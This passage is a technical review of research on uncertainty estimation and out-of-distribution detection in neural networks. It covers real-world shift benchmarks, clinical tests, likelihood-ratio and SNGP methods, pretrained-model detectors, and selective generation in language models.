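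The Shifts datasets, often mentioned alongside these benchmarks, follow a different procedure. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) cite the 2019 study only to support the statement that averaging models had become the standard approach. Their data come from weather forecasting, translation and self-driving cars, and the shifts are real changes of climate, language or city rather than corruptions added to the data. They score models with a retention curve, which tracks the error that remains as a person replaces the model's least certain predictions with correct answers, a few at a time. A model does well if it makes few errors or if it is least certain about the predictions it gets wrong.

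In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) used the Shifts weather data to try out new measures for regression. They did not cite the 2019 study, which suggests that interest in testing under shift extended beyond that study's influence.

Testing habits changed slowly, at least for real data. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), evaluation on real-world data was not yet standard in machine-learning papers. By July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg treated shift benchmarks, alongside the usual measures, as ordinary evidence for comparing uncertainty methods. They still listed calibration under shift as an open research direction. Their survey is good evidence of what specialists now expect, but it doesn't establish how many new papers run such tests.

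### Do artificial corruptions resemble real change?

A new hospital scanner does not change images in five evenly graded steps of blur, like those used in the 2019 study. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) criticised the study on this point in *Trust Issues*, arguing that robustness to artificial corruption does not guarantee robustness in a clinic. They trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital from the first 48 hours of records for each stay. One dataset covered about 21,000 stays at a Boston hospital and the other about 38,000 at hospitals across the United States.

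They left certain groups out of training, such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy, and then tested whether the models' predictions were less certain for those patients. The uncertainty methods, including ensembles and dropout, failed to pick out the missing groups, except for newborns, who differed most from the other patients.

Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied single measurements by factors of 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most of the models became more confident as the values became more extreme, and their AUROC fell well below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The researchers attribute this to the way a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions that extend indefinitely. An extreme value can land deep inside one of these regions, far from the boundaries where the model is uncertain. Averaging several classifiers widens the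 uncertain zone around the boundaries, but the combined prediction remains confident in most of the space farther away.

These results undermine the 2019 findings less than they first appear to, because the two studies tested different things. Ulmer and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals that a patient comes from an unfamiliar group, while Ovadia and colleagues mostly tested whether stated probabilities match outcomes. If a model predicts just as well for an unfamiliar group, its confidence need not fall. Emergency admissions are more worrying, because models that had never trained on them barely detected them as unfamiliar and also predicted their deaths much less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 against about 0.85 for patients in general.

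On the Shifts data, how well an uncertainty measure detects shifted data can differ greatly from how well it identifies wrong predictions. For temperature forecasts in unfamiliar climates, disagreement among the ensemble's members detected the shift better than total variance did, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.66, but total variance was better at identifying wrong forecasts. In the driving data, the uncertainty of two five-model ensembles hardly distinguished new cities and weather from familiar ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.51.

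Ensembles kept some of their advantage under real shift. Averaging ten models cut the typical temperature error in unfamiliar climates from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, using scans from France and the Netherlands for training and scans from a hospital in Lausanne for testing. Lesion outlines were scored out of 100 for overlap with experts' outlines, and a standard network's score fell from 67.6 to 55.8 in Lausanne. An ensemble of five scored slightly higher in both settings, but its score fell nearly as much, from 68.9 to 57.5. The ensemble's uncertainty was more useful for finding errors. The area under its retention curve in Lausanne was 7.40, compared with 9.87 for single networks (lower is better).

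Tests on real data still have limits. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge in *Shifts 2.0* that a model may get "lucky" on any fixed set of shifts and then fail in use. They add that nobody yet knows how best to present uncertainty about each point in a brain scan so that it helps clinicians without distracting them. Researchers can also control the strength of artificial corruptions, but not of real shifts, which lets them see where a method starts to fail.

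### Newer architectures

The 2019 image results came from convolutional networks, which detect local patterns and were then the standard design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) examined the same question with 180 image models from 16 families. Calibration still worsened with corruption, but much more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two newer designs without convolutions. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

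Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures best calibrated on ordinary images were the best calibrated on several shifted datasets, including new photographs and artistic renditions. They compared architectures, whereas the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues held the architecture fixed and compared ways of correcting or averaging its predictions. This difference may explain why the two findings seem to conflict. A good score on ordinary data may therefore be a reasonable guide to choosing an architecture but a poor guide to choosing a calibration method for it.

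The effect of pretraining data on calibration is less settled. Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining one family of convolutional models on roughly 300 times more data had no consistent effect on calibration, which they measured on ordinary images after temperature scaling. In the Plex experiments, Vision Transformers pretrained on the larger of two datasets were consistently better calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images. The difference in architecture or the temperature scaling might explain why the results differ, but neither study isolates the cause.

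Minderer and colleagues also warn that the ECE estimate depends on how many groups the researcher sorts predictions into, and that the resulting bias varies with the model's accuracy. For one family of networks, more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending only on the number of groups. Dropout's lead of 0.003 over ensembles on CIFAR-10 is too small to be strong evidence of better calibration, especially as the ensembles were more accurate.

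Calibration may also matter less than accuracy when the two conflict. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, in a setting where a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every fixed penalty they tried, as long as the models declined no more than about 70% of cases.

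## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: work with Liu, Ren and Fort

A classifier for skin conditions should become less confident when a photograph is blurred, but should reject a photograph of a carpet. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed training a second model to estimate how probable each input is, and withholding the classifier's prediction when that probability is low. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this idea on modern neural networks and found that it can fail completely.

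### When unfamiliar images look more probable

They trained Glow, a model that calculates p(x) exactly, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on images of house numbers. They measured improbability in bits per colour value, so a lower number means a more probable image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

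The same thing happened when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they used two other kinds of model. Averaging five separately trained models, as in a deep ensemble, hardly changed the result. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more probable.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem to the spread of the data. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and is then given values with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Ignoring a constant, the log-density of a value *x* is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 for the familiar values and −0.125 for the new ones. The new values score higher because they lie closer to the peak. In the same way, an image with every pixel near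 the average gets the highest density, even though hardly any familiar image with thousands of pixels looks like that. Images of a single colour scored highest of all.

Their derivation covers a simplified version of Glow and uses an approximation that they admit is crude, but it correctly predicted that making images greyer would raise the probability the model assigns to them.

### Subtracting the background

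Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar failure in bacterial DNA. (This Liu is Peter Liu, not the Jeremiah Liu who later developed SNGP.) The probability that their model gave a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which says little about whether the species is a known one. They treated each input as a mixture of background, such as the overall letter frequencies, and meaningful patterns specific to the known classes. To remove the background, they trained a second model and subtracted its log-probability:

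LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

Here p_θ is the model trained on the ordinary data. The background model, p_θ₀, has the same design but is trained on copies of that data with random letters swapped for others, usually at 10–20% of positions. This destroys most of the meaningful patterns but leaves the general background statistics largely intact. If both models capture these statistics equally well, their effect on the score cancels out, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

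Suppose a sequence from a known species has a log-probability of −338 under the main model and −344 under the background model, while a sequence from an unknown species has −335 under both. The unknown sequence looks more familiar under the main model alone, but the log-likelihood ratio is 6 for the known sequence and 0 for the unknown one.

The DNA test imitates how biologists discover bacteria. The model trains on 10 classes known before 2011, and the test adds 60 classes discovered after 2016. Another 60 classes, discovered in between, are used for tuning. Each sequence is 250 letters long. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of sequences in real samples come from bacteria nobody has identified, so the problem is practical.

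Raw probability separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood ratio raised this to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. The gain on images was much larger. For clothing against handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 0.089, far worse than guessing, to 0.994. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

An AUROC of 0.755 means the detector still ranks about one in four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order. The method also needs a suitable damage rate, which the researchers chose using unfamiliar data that was not in the final test. They reported that simulated unfamiliar data could be used instead.

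### SNGP: uncertainty that grows with distance

A likelihood ratio needs two models besides the classifier, and an ensemble needs several classifiers. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried to get good uncertainty estimates from a single network, using a method called SNGP. The method addresses a fault that Ulmer and colleagues found with hospital data, where an ordinary classifier can be very confident about inputs far from its training data.

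Liu and colleagues first asked what a model should predict under the worst possible labels for unfamiliar inputs. Under the Brier score or the NLL, the best strategy is to mix the learned prediction with an even split across the classes, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar. If the skin classifier predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but the photograph has only a 40% chance of being familiar, the best prediction becomes (0.48, 0.28, 0.24). To do this, a network needs a measure of how far an input lies from its training data. SNGP provides one in three steps.

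**Preserve distances inside the network.** A network turns an input *x* into a list of internal features, *h(x)*. If it gives the carpet and a patch of eczema nearly the same features, no later layer can tell them apart. SNGP therefore aims for

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖, with 0 < L₁ < 1 < L₂

The left side stops the network from mapping different inputs too close together, and the right side stops it from magnifying small differences too much. Many modern networks consist of residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by at most a factor α below 1, each layer multiplies distances by between 1 − α and 1 + α. With ten such layers and α = 0.1, the whole network keeps distances between 0.35 and 2.59 times their original size. During training, SNGP applies spectral normalisation, which estimates how far each layer's weights can stretch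 any input and scales the weights down if the estimate exceeds a limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the limit rises. With α = 0.9, ten layers could shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that, to perform well, convolutional layers needed a looser limit than their theory assumes, and that some other mechanism might be at work.

SNGP replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. SNGP measures similarity as exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), where h and h′ are the features of the two inputs. The similarity is 1 when the features are identical, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Comparing every input with every training example would take too long, so SNGP passes the features through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions and learns weights only for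 their outputs.

**Let the variance grow.** If φ(x) is the list of cosine outputs, the variance for a given class is

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x), where V⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives the class for example *i*. Each example lowers the variance for inputs with similar features, so an input unlike any training example keeps most of its initial variance. In the 2022 version of the method, the network divides its raw scores by √(1 + π·var/8) before turning them into probabilities. A variance of about 7.6 has the same effect as a temperature of 2. SNGP's effective temperature therefore varies with the input, whereas temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input.

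### How SNGP compares with ensembles

SNGP takes one pass through the network. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, it needed 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. On corrupted images, its ECE was 0.090, close to the ensemble's 0.087 and below the ordinary network's 0.153. The ensemble was more accurate on those images, at 77.9% compared with SNGP's 74.6%.

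Liu, Padhy and colleagues extended the tests in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022). The table gives their AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The chatbot test uses requests outside the 150 services the model knows, and the DNA test is the one from 2019.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of SNGPs |
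|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Chatbot requests | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.687 |

SNGP roughly matches the ensemble with a fraction of the computation, but the evidence for its first step, spectral normalisation, is mixed. The Gaussian process layer did as well without it on CIFAR-10, but on chatbot requests it made a real difference and also cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.075 to 0.014. None of the methods in the table came near the 0.755 the likelihood ratio had reached on DNA.

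Whether SNGP beats an ensemble also depends on how researchers score a model's uncertainty. In the 2020 paper, SNGP was better than the ensemble at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes, but the ensemble did better in the 2022 table. The 2020 paper used a different detection measure and an uncertainty score that tends to favour distance-aware models, while the 2022 paper used plain confidence.

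Since SNGP improves each network and an ensemble combines several, Liu and colleagues recommended using both where resources allow. Combining them improved detection in every test in the table but sometimes worsened calibration. The ECE rose from 0.013 for one SNGP to 0.039 for an ensemble of them on ImageNet, and from 0.019 to 0.049 on DNA.

Other groups soon attached different probabilistic models to networks with spectral normalisation. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP medium to high for both detection and calibration, and deep ensembles high for both. They rate a group of rival single-pass methods high for detection, including DDU, which measures how densely the training data fill the feature space. Their rating of SNGP rests mainly on the 2022 paper by its developers, so it is not independent confirmation. They consider it an open question whether a small ensemble of such networks could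 recover most of a full ensemble's quality.

### Pretrained models and similar datasets

By 2021, several methods could tell CIFAR-100 photographs from house numbers almost perfectly. Separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 was much harder because their classes are very similar (CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has trucks), and the best published AUROC was about 0.85. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan raised it to 0.96, mostly by starting from a better network.

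They took a Vision Transformer that had already learned from ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. For each class *c* they calculated the average features μ_c, along with one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. A new image's score was its distance to the nearest class:

min over c of ½ (f(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The Mahalanobis distance, which others introduced for detection in 2018, counts a difference as larger if the features vary little in that direction. Even without it, the network's plain confidence reached 0.92. The researchers tried the task themselves and scored about 0.96.

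Pretraining alone doesn't explain the gain. A convolutional network pretrained on the same images reached only 0.82, and a larger one reached 0.90, while the convolution-free MLP-Mixer reached 0.95. Using labels in pretraining also helped. A transformer pretrained without labels scored 0.89, while one of similar accuracy pretrained with them scored 0.93.

The images treated as unfamiliar may also not have been new to the network. ImageNet-21k covers thousands of everyday categories, so pretraining almost certainly included trucks, dogs and aeroplanes. This is no reason to avoid such a network in practice, but the test measures whether it can recognise which classes belong to the current task, and is weaker evidence of how it handles objects that were absent from all its training data.

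On bacterial DNA, Fort and colleagues reported an improvement from 0.66, the score for an earlier classifier's confidence, to 0.77. Ren and Lakshminarayanan had themselves published a score of 0.755 for the likelihood ratio two years earlier, so the gain over that method was only about 0.02. The new model had also pretrained on unlabelled sequences from the tuning set, which included unknown bacteria, though not the classes in the final test.

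A few labelled examples of what to reject helped more. One image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. With ten examples per unknown class, the DNA score reached 0.86. This approach is useful to a clinic that keeps receiving the same kind of stray photograph, but less useful for unexpected kinds of input. The researchers also used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, without fine-tuning it. Giving it the names of the unfamiliar classes, but no pictures of them, raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.95.

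*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) had already reported a similar result, that pretrained language models detect unfamiliar text "surprisingly well". Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan extended the idea to images and DNA, and to the hard case where unfamiliar classes resemble familiar ones.

### Language models that can decline to answer

Language models write sequences of any length, many of which mean the same thing, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list. Ren, Lakshminarayanan and five others addressed this problem in the 2022 paper "Out-of-distribution detection and selective generation for conditional language models" (listed in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, 2023). Conditional models write in response to a given text, as in translation or summarisation. Selective generation means releasing some outputs and withholding others,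 as the eye clinic accepts confident diagnoses and refers the rest.

Gillis and Trappenberg cite that paper in their 2026 account of uncertainty in large language models. They see methods of this kind as the clearest step towards a measure with a well-defined meaning, but say these methods so far work only in narrow settings. Their table of methods for large language models includes neither SNGP nor the likelihood ratio.

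The methods that do appear mostly start from the model's answers. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers, groups those that imply each other and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. If ten answers have different wording, treating them as ten different predictions gives an entropy of 2.30. If eight of them share one meaning and two share another, the entropy over meanings is 0.50. Researchers have used semantic entropy to detect made-up answers.

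A language model can also score its own answer. Gillis and Trappenberg describe these scores as easy to obtain but fragile, with calibration that worsens under dataset shift or adversarial prompts. More generally, most current scores are rules of thumb that researchers justify by showing that they correlate with errors, but that correlation may not hold for a different model, prompt or subject.

The survey cites 2025 work by Kirsch which found that the nominally independent members of an ensemble disagree less as models get larger, so their disagreement becomes a weaker signal of epistemic uncertainty.

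### Who did the work

Nalisnick and his four co-authors, including Lakshminarayanan, were all at DeepMind. Lakshminarayanan was still at DeepMind for the likelihood-ratio paper, while its other authors, including Ren and Jasper Snoek, were at Google Research. He and Ren were the corresponding authors, and a footnote lists him as a mentor.

Jeremiah Liu was the first author of both SNGP papers, and listed affiliations with Harvard and Google Research on the first. Dustin Tran co-wrote both. Snoek is acknowledged in the 2020 paper and is an author of the 2022 paper, on which Liu, Shreyas Padhy and Ren shared equal credit. Liu later co-wrote Plex. Fort was at Stanford when he and Ren contributed equally to the 2021 paper, with Lakshminarayanan as last author.

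The mentor footnote is the only direct evidence in these papers that he supervised anyone, and it doesn't specify whom. The author lists show that he worked regularly with a group of collaborators, but not that he managed them.
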